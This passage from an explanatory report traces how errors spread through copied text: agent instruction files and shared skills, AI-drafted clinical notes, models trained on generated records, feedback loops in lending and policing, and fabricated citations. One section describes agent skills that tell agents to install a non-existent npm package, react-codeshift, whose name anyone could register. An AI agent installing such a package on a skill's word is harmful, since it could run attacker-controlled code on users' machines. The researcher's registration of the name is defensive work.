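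Copying between projects seems to be rare. Only 1 per cent of the sets are near-duplicates of another owner's, and 3.4 per cent share a paragraph word for word with the files of at least two other owners. Instructions about one project's folders and commands are of little use in another, which probably limits the copying. Developers had also changed 81.8 per cent of the sets since their creation.

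Within a project, several agents may need the same instructions. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* reports that 42.2 per cent of popular repositories with such files keep them in more than one format, so someone may correct one file and forget the other. Many developers avoid this by making one file point to the other. Of the 2,388 repositories in Zarzycki's census with both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, only 598 keep separate content in each.

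It is uncertain whether the files improve an agent's work. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites a test at ETH Zurich in which the files tended to lower the success rate and raised the cost of running the model by over 20 per cent. Zarzycki calls the results of such tests mixed. An organisation can therefore adopt and maintain a procedure for its agents without knowing whether it helps.

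### Skills made for sharing

A *skill* is a package of instructions, often with code, that an agent uses for one kind of task, such as reviewing code or editing spreadsheets. Developers publish skills so that others can add them to their agents. *SkillsBench* (2026) counted about 2 million skills, though the same skill can appear in more than one source. Hardly any existed before October 2025. On the busiest day, in April 2026, people added 33,692.

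Copying is much more common among agent skills than among project instructions. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 137,470 skills from one public registry. Exact duplicates made up 14.6 per cent. When modified versions were included, 66.8 per cent of skills had at least one near-copy, and 95.3 per cent of the matching pairs had different authors. Registries do not record which skill was copied from which, so a developer who corrects the original has no list of the copies.

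The 14.6 per cent figure is much more reliable than the 66.8 per cent figure. The software scored roughly 5 billion pairs and matched about 1 million. If it wrongly matched one pair in 10,000, half a million of those matches would be false. A test on 150 unrelated pairs is too small to rule out that error rate. One chain of matches connects 61,651 skills, which can hardly all be versions of the same original. Zhu and colleagues also stress that two similar skills may have developed independently.

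A copied skill does not always include the dangerous code. Zhu and colleagues examined near-copies of 938 skills that contained security-relevant code, such as passwords written into the file. Only 16 per cent of the near-copies contained the same kind of code. They also traced 22 skills that attackers had loaded with malicious software, and found that most of the closely similar skills shared only the legitimate text. Similarity does not show which version came first, so the attackers may have copied the harmless ones.

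Skills can also cause trouble without an attacker. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), a study of 138,133 skill files, warns that a well-meant skill may contain unsafe commands or assume the file locations of its author's computer. These details may work for the author but fail for everyone else. Maintenance does not reliably remove them. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) found that many changes to skills refined or completed the text, while verification and security work remained underdeveloped.

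### A package that did not exist

In January 2026, the security researcher Charlie Eriksen traced one generated error through copies of a skill in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. The skill told agents to run `react-codeshift` from npm, the public registry where JavaScript developers download reusable software, but no such package had ever existed. The name looks like a blend of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

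Eriksen traced the invented name to a single commit on 17 October 2025, which added 47 AI-generated skills to a public repository. At least two of the skills contained the name. He saw no sign that a person had reviewed them. Aikido, the security company that published his report, says more cautiously elsewhere that nobody reviewed the output, or at least nobody tested it.

By January, 237 repositories contained the invented name. About 100 were *forks*, complete copies of a repository that anyone can make with a click, and still had the file in its original place. One user had copied the file into more than 30 repositories. Someone had translated the skill into Japanese, and someone else had replaced the command that runs the package with one from a different tool, but both had kept the name.

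Fewer people trusted the skill than the count of 237 repositories suggests. A fork copies everything in a repository, including files its new owner never opens, and none of the 237 was a major project.

Anyone can register an unused name on npm and so control the software that an agent or a person installs by following the instruction. Eriksen registered the name and published an empty package. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal because automated services copy and scan every new package. Such downloads usually stop after that, but this package continued to get between one and four a day. Eriksen thinks these come from agents following the skill. That is the most likely explanation, although download counts don't show whether a download came from an agent or a curious developer.

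Registering the name protected all 237 copies from this attack without anyone editing them, because every copy sent agents to the same registry. The instructions were still wrong, since the empty package did none of the work they described. If a skill recommended a weak security setting instead, someone would have to correct each copy.

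## Records and decisions that shape later decisions

A medical record consists largely of earlier judgements. If a doctor writes "possible pneumonia" on Monday, the doctor on duty on Tuesday may order an X-ray because of it and copy the phrase into her own note. By Friday the phrase may appear in five notes, which look like five separate opinions even though only the first doctor formed one.

### Copied notes before AI

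*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) measured this kind of copying in 104 million notes, written from 2015 to 2020 about nearly two million patients at Penn Medicine, an American health system. A word counted as duplicated if it was part of a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record.

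By this test, 50.1 per cent of the 33 billion words were duplicates. The share rose from 33.0 per cent in 2015 notes to 54.2 per cent in 2020 notes. Authors repeated their own text in 54.1 per cent of cases and another author's in 45.9 per cent, though shared templates may account for some of that.

Steinkamp and colleagues attribute copying to the software rather than to careless staff. The software requires a new note for each encounter and a separate one for each author, so copying is the main way to keep old but relevant information in view. Banning copying would leave that information scattered over hundreds of notes. But copying also makes records long. A doctor who sees ten patients with records of median length has about 85 pages to read, which makes any one statement harder to check.

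Steinkamp and colleagues warn that a mistake can spread through a record until nobody can correct it, because there are too many copies and no way to mark a statement as wrong. They did not count mistakes, however, so the 50.1 per cent measures only how much text people copied.

### Notes that AI drafts

Many clinicians now start their notes from a draft written by a language model. An *AI scribe* records the conversation with a patient, and the model turns the recording into a draft note. In the process that *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* describes, the clinician then reviews, edits and signs the draft, and the signature serves as approval of the note.

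*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 73 per cent of 2,203 American hospitals surveyed in 2025 used such tools. The share using generative AI for any purpose had risen from 32 to 77 per cent in a year. Hospitals also used AI to read the record, with 34 per cent generating discharge summaries and 33 per cent summarising patients' charts for nurses starting a shift.

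Individual doctors report much lower use than hospitals do. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, conducted early that year, 28 per cent used AI to document visits, charts or billing codes. The same share used it to summarise charts, up from 12 per cent in 2024. The gap is unsurprising because a hospital can count as a user when only some of its staff use the tool. Neither survey measured what share of notes AI drafts, but *Beyond human ears* cites one health system where more than 7,000 doctors used AI scribes in over 2.5 million encounters in 14 months.

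*Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025, of whom 141 used an AI scribe. Of these users, 55 per cent rated its notes better than standard ones, while 32 per cent saw errors often or always. For 14 per cent, the errors had significant to critical implications. The survey doesn't show how many errors remained after the doctors edited the drafts.

### When another model reads the note

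In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested how AI-written text in a record affects the next model that reads it. They used 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database of real records that predates language models. For each admission, a model read the notes written before discharge and drafted the part of the discharge summary that describes the patient's stay.

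One test concerned *diagnostic overcall*, in which AI records an unsupported possible diagnosis that a clinician would have left out. Liu and colleagues give the example of a patient who keeps asking whether a cancer has returned. The doctor writes that this is unlikely, but only because the patient asked. A model might take the note to mean that the doctor is seriously considering a recurrence.

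To create overcalls, the model Qwen3.8-27B first rephrased a passage from an existing note without changing its meaning. It then added a diagnosis absent from the record, worded as possible or not ruled out. Some of these diagnoses often accompany the patient's main illness (related) and others rarely do (unrelated). The reading model summarised the record with and without the addition. Liu and colleagues counted a diagnosis as carried forward only if it appeared in the summary made with the addition and not in the one made without it.

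The main reading model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, carried forward 24.6 per cent of the related diagnoses and 16.1 per cent of the unrelated ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Five other reading models carried forward between 5.8 and 31.2 per cent of related diagnoses and between 2.5 and 23.9 per cent of unrelated ones. Gemma always kept the diagnoses it carried forward as possibilities. Across all the models, an inserted possibility became a confirmed diagnosis in at most 0.6 per cent of cases.

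These results are partly explained by the instructions from Liu and colleagues, which told the readers to rely only on the notes and to preserve any doubt the notes expressed. A model that follows these instructions will sometimes repeat an unfounded possibility, because nothing in the record marks it as unfounded. The two readers rated most accurate also carried forward the most, so switching to a better summariser may not help.

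The wording of the insertion seems to matter too. When a second model, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, wrote the overcalls, the main reader carried forward only 10.2 per cent of the related ones. Nemotron typically added five or six words, compared with 16 for Qwen, and insertions of similar length were carried forward at similar rates.

A clinician on the team checked 24 pairs of summaries against the full records without knowing which summary came from the altered record. The clinician agreed with the automatic scoring in 22 cases, but judged only 14 of the 24 insertions to be overcalls. Most of the other ten were reasonable given the record. The figures of 24.6 and 16.1 per cent therefore probably include some diagnoses that a doctor could properly have mentioned.

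The main reader carried forward seven of the 14 genuine overcalls, and the clinician thought five of those seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Liu and colleagues deliberately filled half the sample with diagnoses that the automatic scoring had marked as carried forward, so seven out of 14 is not an estimate of how often overcalls are carried forward.

The overcalls had little effect on ordinary quality scores. Only two of 70 comparisons showed a detectable change, and both changes were small. A hospital that monitored only the general quality of its summaries would probably miss the problem.

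Liu and colleagues tested a single round of reading and writing. If each later model saw only the previous summary, a possibility with a 24.6 per cent chance of being kept in one round would remain after two rounds about 6 per cent of the time. A model might see only a summary when a patient arrives at another hospital with just a letter. Within one hospital, the original note stays in the record, so a later model can find the possibility there even if several summaries have dropped it, and each summary that repeats it adds another place to find it.

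In the other test, Liu and colleagues inserted accurate-looking material instead of doubtful diagnoses. They had Qwen summarise the earlier notes, then added the summaries to the record so that they made up between 5 and 50 per cent of its length. For comparison, they inserted the same amount of copied human text or standard template wording.

Adding copied and template text to the record had little effect on the discharge summaries, but adding AI summaries made them slightly worse. When inserted text made up half the record, the discharge summaries' accuracy rating, on a scale of one to five, was 0.47 points lower with AI summaries than with randomly copied snippets. This difference is about half the run-to-run variation in one model's summaries, although a text-similarity score fell for all seven readers tested.

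The decline must come from what the AI summaries contain rather than their wording, because scores barely moved when Qwen merely rephrased the copied human notes. With the AI summaries in the record, the readers wrote longer discharge summaries with more claims that the clinician's version lacked. Claims that contradicted the clinician's version hardly increased, so some of the measured loss may come from true but unnecessary detail.

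### Training on generated records

Liu's readers received the generated text in their context. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when generated records become training data.

Researchers trained a model on real clinical documents and had it write a synthetic set. A fresh copy of the original model then trained only on that set and wrote the next set, and so on for four rounds. Because every round began with the same model, the damage came from the data, not from training one model repeatedly.

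In one experiment, GPT-2, a small and old language model, learned from 216,307 chest X-ray reports, then in each later round from reports generated in the round before. The number of different words in its reports fell from 12,078 to about 200. The sample from the fourth round did not mention masses, nodules or fractures. Rare findings are especially at risk because the model cannot learn a finding from reports that omit it.

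He, Xiang and colleagues also measured how well the models could still predict real clinical text. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = P(text)^(−1/n)

In an experiment with 790 clinical notes, the models' perplexity on real notes rose from 17 to 787, and the number of different medical terms fell from 656 to 222. A perplexity of 17 means that a model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. The models also became very confident in predicting text like their own, so a developer who tested them only on synthetic records would see an improvement.

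Vocabulary size can also mislead. When the larger Qwen3-8B trained on the notes of 1,000 glaucoma patients, its vocabulary grew from 11,195 to 37,456 words, but many of the new words were irrelevant, and terms for types of glaucoma became 78.5 per cent rarer.

Another model wrote reports from real chest X-rays. Its training images were real in every round, and only the reports were synthetic. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" despite a dangerous abnormality, rose from 13.3 to 40.3 per cent. By the fourth round, fewer than one report in a hundred was unique, so the model was barely responding to the images.

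Some of the detailed results conflict. In one analysis, detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) fell from 82 to 30 per cent. In another, the model reported pneumothorax in 95 per cent of images but also classified 95 per cent as normal. A labelling program that counted "no pneumothorax" as a diagnosis of pneumothorax could produce such a result, but the paper does not give this explanation. The sharp loss of variety is much better established than the figures for particular diseases.

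Two physicians also edited 100 generated discharge summaries until they were acceptable. They rewrote 57 per cent of the text from the model trained on real summaries, 65 per cent from the next model and about 88 per cent from each of the last two. The first model already performed poorly, so these figures don't show what would happen to a good one.

He, Xiang and colleagues then tried several remedies with GPT-2, using 5,000 radiology reports per round except where the table lists a different number. Before GPT-2 was trained on any synthetic data, its perplexity on real reports was about 5.4.

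| Training data | Perplexity on real reports after four rounds | Different words in generated reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic only | 211.5 | 62 |
| Synthetic only, growing to 25,000 reports | 346.6 | 84 |
| 25% real | 8.2 | 43 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.1 | 93 |
| 50% real | 6.8 | Not stated |
| 75% real | 6.2 | Not stated |

More synthetic data did not help. Training on a mix with a quarter real data restored most of the model's ability to predict real reports, but its output was still extremely repetitive. Filtering the data to keep the synthetic reports most like real ones and the most unusual real reports roughly doubled the vocabulary to 93 words, which is still far too few for radiology.

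The synthetic-only condition is harsher than what a hospital is likely to create. Hospitals hold years of human-written records, clinicians correct drafts, and new patients bring findings that did not come from a model. He, Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that contamination may be more gradual in practice. Their mixed conditions are more realistic, but nobody corrected the synthetic reports in those either before the next model trained on them.

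### Outcomes that nobody observes

A false "no acute findings" can also discourage doctors from ordering another test, so the result that would prove the report wrong never enters the record. In the invented hospital, if every patient has the blood test at six weeks, the records contain no results from the second week, and no one can tell from them how much kidney damage an earlier test would have caught.

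A past decision can determine whether anyone observes the outcome. This problem is called *selective labels*, a term from *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues. In bail decisions, the paper's example, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that person before trial.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the same problem while advising a company that made very small loans. Loan officers had decided who got money, and the company had repayment data only for the people they approved. If an AI system would have rejected one of those borrowers, D'Amour could check whether the borrower had defaulted, but had no data for checking cases where the system would have approved someone the officers had refused.

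Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and officers approve 600. An AI system would have approved 700, including 500 of the people the officers approved. Of those 500, 30 defaulted. The officers rejected the other 200, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid. If all of them had repaid, the default rate among the system's 700 would be about 4 per cent (30 defaults). If none had, it would be about 33 per cent (230 defaults). Collecting more records of loans the officers approved would not narrow this range.

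A lender's records show when an approved borrower misses a payment, but not whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A model that learns from those records can therefore correct loan officers' excessive trust in some applicants, but it has little basis for correcting their excessive suspicion of others.

A randomised trial can recover some of the missing information. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which officers see the AI's recommendation for a randomly chosen half of the applicants. Both halves then contain about the same number of people who would default if they got a loan. If officers with AI advice approve 20 fewer of these people, they refused about 20 more. The lender can therefore compare the two ways of deciding without knowing which refused applicants would have defaulted.

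The trial can narrow the estimate of how the AI would perform alone, but can't make it exact. The estimate also relies on the assumption that a loan's outcome depends on whether the applicant gets it, not on who or what made the decision.

### Two districts and one officer

Selective observation can become a feedback loop when a model's output determines where people look next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows this mathematically for one police officer and two districts.

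Suppose the balls in an urn represent crime data, with red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each day a police officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, one more ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The draw represents a system that sends patrols where the data show more crime.

In this example, the urn starts with one ball of each colour, and crime is equally common in both districts. If the officer happens to find the first crime in A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black. The chance of patrolling A is now two in three, so the next recorded crime is more likely to come from A.

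After many days, the share of red balls settles at a value drawn at random from a Beta(n_A, n_B) distribution, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. The officer could therefore patrol A nine days in ten forever and never discover that the districts are alike.

Now suppose that a patrol finds crime with probability 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B. The chance that the next added ball is red is

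0.10 × n_A / (0.10 × n_A + 0.11 × n_B)

This is always slightly below A's current share of the balls, so A's share tends to shrink. Ensign and colleagues prove that it ends at zero, which means that a difference of one percentage point is enough to eventually send every patrol to B.

The eventual result can take a very long time to appear. On average, A's count grows roughly as B's count raised to the power of 10/11. For A's share to fall from a half to a tenth, the number of balls for B would have to grow by a factor of 9¹¹, or about 31 billion. When the difference is this small, the early accidents and the historical data would matter far more in any real city than the final result. The shift is faster when the difference is larger or when the system discards old data.

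Crimes that residents report also enter the data, whether or not an officer is nearby. The table shows the long-run results for A. The third row is calculated from Ensign and colleagues' formula, giving equal weight to residents' reports and officers' discoveries.

| Crime rates and data | Correct share of patrols for A | Share in the urn model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both 10%, discoveries only, one ball each | 50% | Anywhere from 0 to 100% |
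| A 10%, B 11%, discoveries only | 47.6% | 0% |
| A 10%, B 11%, half weight on residents' reports | 47.6% | 46.4% |

Residents' reports almost remove the error in this example. But the model assumes that the reports reflect the true crime rate equally well in both districts. Ensign and colleagues note considerable evidence that real reporting is skewed by area and type of crime.

They also ran simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, California. The region with the most recorded incidents had 609, and a randomly chosen region had seven. Estimates of actual drug use were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, so the first region should have received 61 per cent of patrols. When the urn model used only data on incidents that patrols discovered, it sent every patrol to the first region. A simulation of PredPol, a commercial system that some American police forces used, varied widely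 from run to run and did not settle at the right share.

The proposed correction discards some of the data. If 90 per cent of patrols go to A and 10 per cent go to B, the system ignores 90 per cent of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10 per cent of those they discover in B. If the two places have equal crime rates, the amounts that remain are equal, because they are proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 in A and 0.1 × 0.9 in B. With this change, the simulations moved to about the correct shares. The correction works only if the police know how likely the system was to send an officer to each place, and if officers find crime in proportion to how much there is.

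### Predictions that change the outcome

In the urn model, patrols change what the police record but not how much crime occurs. Some predictions change the outcomes they predict, which researchers call *performative prediction*. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) credits Perdomo and colleagues with introducing the framework in 2020.

Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise once people use it. The *performative risk* is the model's average error on the data it helps to create:

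PR(θ) = average error of θ on D(θ)

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on D(θ) produces the same model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* points out that a stable model can still have a very high performative risk.

Credit gives a simple illustration. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes how a bank's prediction about a client determines the interest rate, which then changes the client's finances. Suppose that 5 per cent of a group would default at the lowest rate, and that a higher predicted risk p leads to a higher rate and more defaults:

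actual default rate = 0.05 + 0.5 × p

If the bank first predicts that 20 per cent of borrowers will default, 15 per cent do. The bank retrains its model and predicts 15 per cent, and 12.5 per cent default. With further retraining, the predicted and actual rates both settle at 10 per cent. The model then looks perfectly accurate in the bank's records, although half of the defaults happen only because of the prediction.

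A prediction of zero would give a lower average error than the stable prediction of 10 per cent. If the error on each loan is the squared difference between the prediction and the result, with 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, the average is 0.05 at zero and 0.09 at 10 per cent. The error is lower at zero because fewer people default and their behaviour is easier to predict. Ordinary retraining would never find the prediction of zero, because it treats the latest default rate as a fact about the borrowers rather than partly a result of the prediction.

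Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that accurate predictions can always be found efficiently, however the predictions influence the data. But those predictions are often undesirable, so a record of accurate predictions is weak evidence that a decision system is doing good.

Acting on a prediction can also make it false. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition in order to prevent it. If doctors treat the flagged patients in time, fewer become ill, and the records may suggest that such patients were never at high risk. A model retrained on those records without information about the treatment could recommend stopping it.

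There is evidence of such effects outside theory and simulation. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* cites Malik (2020), which found that house-price predictions by Zillow, an American property website, directly affect sale prices. A later model trained on those sales would learn partly from how buyers and sellers responded to the earlier predictions.

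## How traceable errors spread and get corrected

The invented hospital's wrong interval would be hard to trace outside the hospital, because many other documents use "six weeks" correctly. A nonsense phrase or a reference to a paper that doesn't exist is much easier to trace. If two documents share such an error, one author probably copied from the other, or both used the same source. This inference fails when two people, or two runs of a model, can make the same mistake independently.

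### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

In November 2022 a Russian chemist noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a paper about removing ibuprofen from wastewater. Scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique, but there is no vegetative kind. The chemist pointed this out on PubPeer, a forum for comments on published papers. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers withdrawn research, reports that the software engineer Alexander Magazinov then found the phrase in several other papers, mostly with authors from Iran.

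Magazinov suggested that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a 1959 article printed in two columns. "Vegetative" is in the left column, opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that reads straight across the page joins them. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found this fault in scans of two papers from the 1950s. They also describe a second likely origin. Two Iranian papers used the phrase in 2017 and 2019, and the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. A translator or translation program could have produced the phrase independently of the scans, so the error may have arisen twice.

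To find out whether language models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to continue. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error was still present in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, released in 2024. From what is known about each model's training data, Snoswell and colleagues concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. But GPT-3 is also more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, and larger models generally memorise more of their training text, so size may explain part of the difference.

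| Link in the chain | Evidence | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scanning software joined the two columns | The scanned pages | Established |
| Translators confused two Farsi words | The one-dot difference and the Iranian papers | Inferred |
| Language models learned the phrase | Completion tests | Established |
| They learned it from Common Crawl | Comparison of training data | Inferred |
| Authors got it from a model | More papers with the phrase in the 2020s | Inferred |

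The evidence is weakest for the last step, in which models put the phrase into new papers. The completion tests used text from papers connected with the phrase, so they don't show that a model would produce it for a chemist who wants help with a methods section. By April 2025 the phrase appeared in 22 papers on Google Scholar, and it had become more common in the 2020s. Authors using models could explain the increase, but so could a business that sells papers and reuses its own text or repeats the same translation error. The ibuprofen paper, published in 2022, matched a Farsi advertisement that offered authorship of a paper.

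Researchers can trace web pages into training data when the training data are public. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a search for pages from Nepenthes, a tool that feeds endless nonsense to the programs that collect web pages for AI training. The search covered over 443 million documents from FineWeb, a training dataset built from Common Crawl, and found one Nepenthes page. The page's timestamp matched Common Crawl's copy to the second. The crawl had captured 34 such pages and FineWeb's filters keep about 3 per cent of them, so about one would be expected. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same check on GPT-3, because the company has not released the model's training data.

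### How common fabricated references are

Fabricated references, which also appeared in the government documents described earlier, are common enough in research papers for studies to count them. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked 2.2 million references in papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Software searched databases and the web for each title, and 16 research assistants then spent about a month checking the ones it could not match. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) used a similar combination of software and manual checks for language technology conferences. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027), a paper for a February 2027 conference, covers research on computing education.

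| | Papers covered | Suspects checked by hand | Confirmed | Share of papers affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381, from 2020 to 2025 | 2,530 references | 739 references in 604 papers | 1.61% in 2025 |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842, from 2024 and 2025 | 2,950 papers | 295 papers | 2.59% in 2025 |
| Denny and colleagues | 5,225, from 2021 to April 2026 | 464 references | 30 references in 14 papers | 2.3% at the largest conference in 2026 |

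All three found a recent rise. Sakai and colleagues counted 20 affected papers in 2024 and 275 in 2025. In Xu's data, the share of affected papers averaged 0.89 per cent from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61 per cent in 2025. At the old rate, about 130 of the 14,607 papers from 2025 would have had an invalid reference, but about 235 did. Errors of the kind people made before they used chatbots may therefore still account for more than half of the 2025 total.

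The shares in the table are not directly comparable because each group counted something different. Xu and colleagues included 136 references that gave a wrong title or other false details for real works. Sakai and colleagues mainly checked references that mentioned particular conferences or the preprint site arXiv. They counted a reference if they could not find the work or if at least two important details were wrong. Denny and colleagues counted a reference only if they could verify that it contained false information, such as a page range that does not exist.

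Most suspicious references turned out to be ordinary mistakes or no mistake at all. More than half of the references that Xu's software flagged were to real papers. In one batch of 828 that Denny and colleagues examined, the most common problem was that a publisher's database had garbled a reference that was correct in the paper. Many others cited real works in an unusual but acceptable form. A researcher who relied on software alone would greatly overstate the number of fabricated references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examines its author's own earlier audit, prompted by a reader's question.

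Software also misses fabrications. Of Denny's 30 confirmed fabricated references, 17 combined a real title with false authors or other false details. Xu's software compared only titles, so it would have accepted most references like these. Denny and colleagues also cite a much larger estimate, based on 2.5 million papers, of 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. It was made by comparing the share of references not found in databases before and after language models became common, so it is reliable only if nothing else changed that share.

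### Invented afresh or copied

A hundred papers can contain false references because each author accepted a new one from a model, or because one author did and the other 99 copied that reference. Better models would reduce the number of new false references, but authors can keep copying existing ones even if models stop inventing references.

The clearest case of copying did not involve AI. The publisher Elsevier made up an article called "The art of writing a scientific article" for a template that showed authors how to format a reference, and some of them left the example in their papers. Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired professor of statistics, tried to find the article and discovered that neither it nor its journal existed. Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017) reports that the made-up article had almost 400 citations, and Harzing's *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019)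 reports over 500 by 2019.

IFLScience reports that the 400 papers were about 0.5 per cent of the 85,000 in the conference series that used the template. Nearly every author deleted the example, but the template had so many users that the nonexistent article was cited more than most real ones.

The most repeated error in Xu's data may also come from a single source. Sixteen papers gave the same wrong title for a real paper on AugMix, a method for making image-recognition models more reliable, and Google Scholar listed 220 citations of the wrong title. The reference-generating button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, supplied that title. Authors often use such buttons. In Xu's survey of 94 researchers, about 73 per cent of those who answered the question relied on Google Scholar's version of a reference, while only 5 per cent copied entries from other papers.

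Xu and colleagues traced one clear case in which later authors copied a wrong reference from a paper at a leading conference. Long chains of copying seem to be unusual at the conferences they studied. The ten most repeated errors account for 48 of the 739 invalid references, and the tenth appears in only two papers. But many of the false references dated from 2025, so other authors had little time to copy them, and the count excludes copies in journals or at other conferences.

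A database can also make a fabricated reference look legitimate. Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent paper on attacking language models listed in Google Scholar, and more than one real paper cited it. The librarian Aaron Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that when Google Scholar finds a reference to a work it cannot locate, it may create an entry from the reference alone. This is useful for old books that exist only in print, but an entry for an imaginary paper collects citations in the same way.

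One such entry credited a nonexistent paper to the education researchers Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva. Williamson, a journal editor, came across a version of it in December 2025, when a submission cited him as the author of an article he had never written. The reference gave the title as "Education governance and datafication" and the source as a 2021 issue of the *European Educational Research Journal*. Williamson (2026) recounts in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* that a web search then turned up the same title with Piattoeva as co-author, a different journal and the year 2022. Tay reports that the Google Scholar entry had 43 citations.

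Those 43 citations may have been generated independently rather than copied from one another. Williamson works on education, governance and datafication, so a model asked for a source on these subjects could easily combine them with his name more than once. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, a summary of research on this case, describes such references as a predictable result of how models generate text. The two versions give different journals and years, which suggests that they were invented separately. Identical page numbers would be stronger evidence of copying than a shared title, because they are much less likely to match by chance.

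Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Tay thinks people may have made these errors without AI, but he notes that the papers come from very poor sources and that their dates may be wrong. He also suspects that Google Scholar grouped slightly different made-up references under the same entry.

Tay observed one way for the error to return to a model. He asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper and got a reply that it existed. The evidence in the reply was a web page that only cited the paper. A paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake because its search found a social media post by the supposed authors. A correction can therefore reach a model through its context as quickly as an error can, if the search finds it.

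Models are less likely to learn a reference this obscure in training and repeat it. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found that models reproduced bibliographic details almost word for word only for papers with more than about 1,000 citations. Models did learn the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which appeared in far fewer than 1,000 papers, but three words are easier to reproduce than a full reference, and the tests gave the models the surrounding text.

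### What happens after someone finds the error

Publishers were slow to correct "vegetative electron microscopy" and disagreed about whether it was wrong. Springer Nature retracted the ibuprofen paper in 2024, more than a year after the chemist's comment, and cited several other problems, including compromised peer review. MDPI changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy" in another paper. Elsevier at first defended a paper that used the phrase. Its editor accepted it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the material came from bacteria. Elsevier had issued a correction by April 2025. Retraction Watch and Snoswell and colleagues describe no other corrections or retractions among the 22 papers.

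A retraction also does not correct the papers that relied on the withdrawn work. In 2014 the neurologist Amie Hiller published a review of vitamin D and Parkinson's disease. Ten of its 63 references were papers by the bone researcher Yoshihiro Sato that journals later retracted. Retraction Watch reports that Hiller alerted readers but the review stayed in place and had been cited 26 times. Someone who cites the review may never see the retraction notices. How much this matters depends on which of the review's conclusions relied on Sato's papers.

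A claim can spread widely before a journal retracts it. In May 2025 a Springer Nature journal published a paper that analysed earlier studies and concluded that ChatGPT improves students' learning. The publisher retracted it in April 2026 because of discrepancies in the analysis, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Ben Williamson reflects on Springer Nature retracted paper on ChatGPT in education* (2026). The paper had been widely cited by then, and RealKM (2026) puts the total at over 500 citations.

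That total shows how widely the claim spread in about a year, but not how long it will stay in use. Most of the citations must have come before the retraction, since RealKM reported the figure only a month later. To measure how long retracted claims last, researchers would need to compare citations after a retraction with those of similar unretracted papers. They would also have to exclude citations that present the paper as an example of a retraction, and those in papers already in press when it was retracted. None of these cases includes such a comparison, so they show that withdrawn claims stay in use but not for how long they typically do.

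### When copying makes an error grow

Whether an error spreads depends on how often people copy it and how often someone catches the copy. Let m be the number of copies people make of each faulty document, and c the share of those copies that reviewers catch. Each faulty document then produces

R = m × (1 − c)

new faulty documents. If R is above 1, the error grows with each round of copying, and if R is below 1, it dies out. The numbers in this table are invented, and assume that people copy each faulty document five times.

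| Share of copies caught | New faulty documents from each one (R) | Expected new ones in round 5 | Expected new ones in round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 1.5 | 7.6 | 58 |
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 85% | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

At 85 per cent, one faulty document leads to an average of only four faulty documents, including itself. A modest improvement in review can therefore make a large difference, and checking references better need not cost much. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that an automated audit of one venue cost about four cents per paper.

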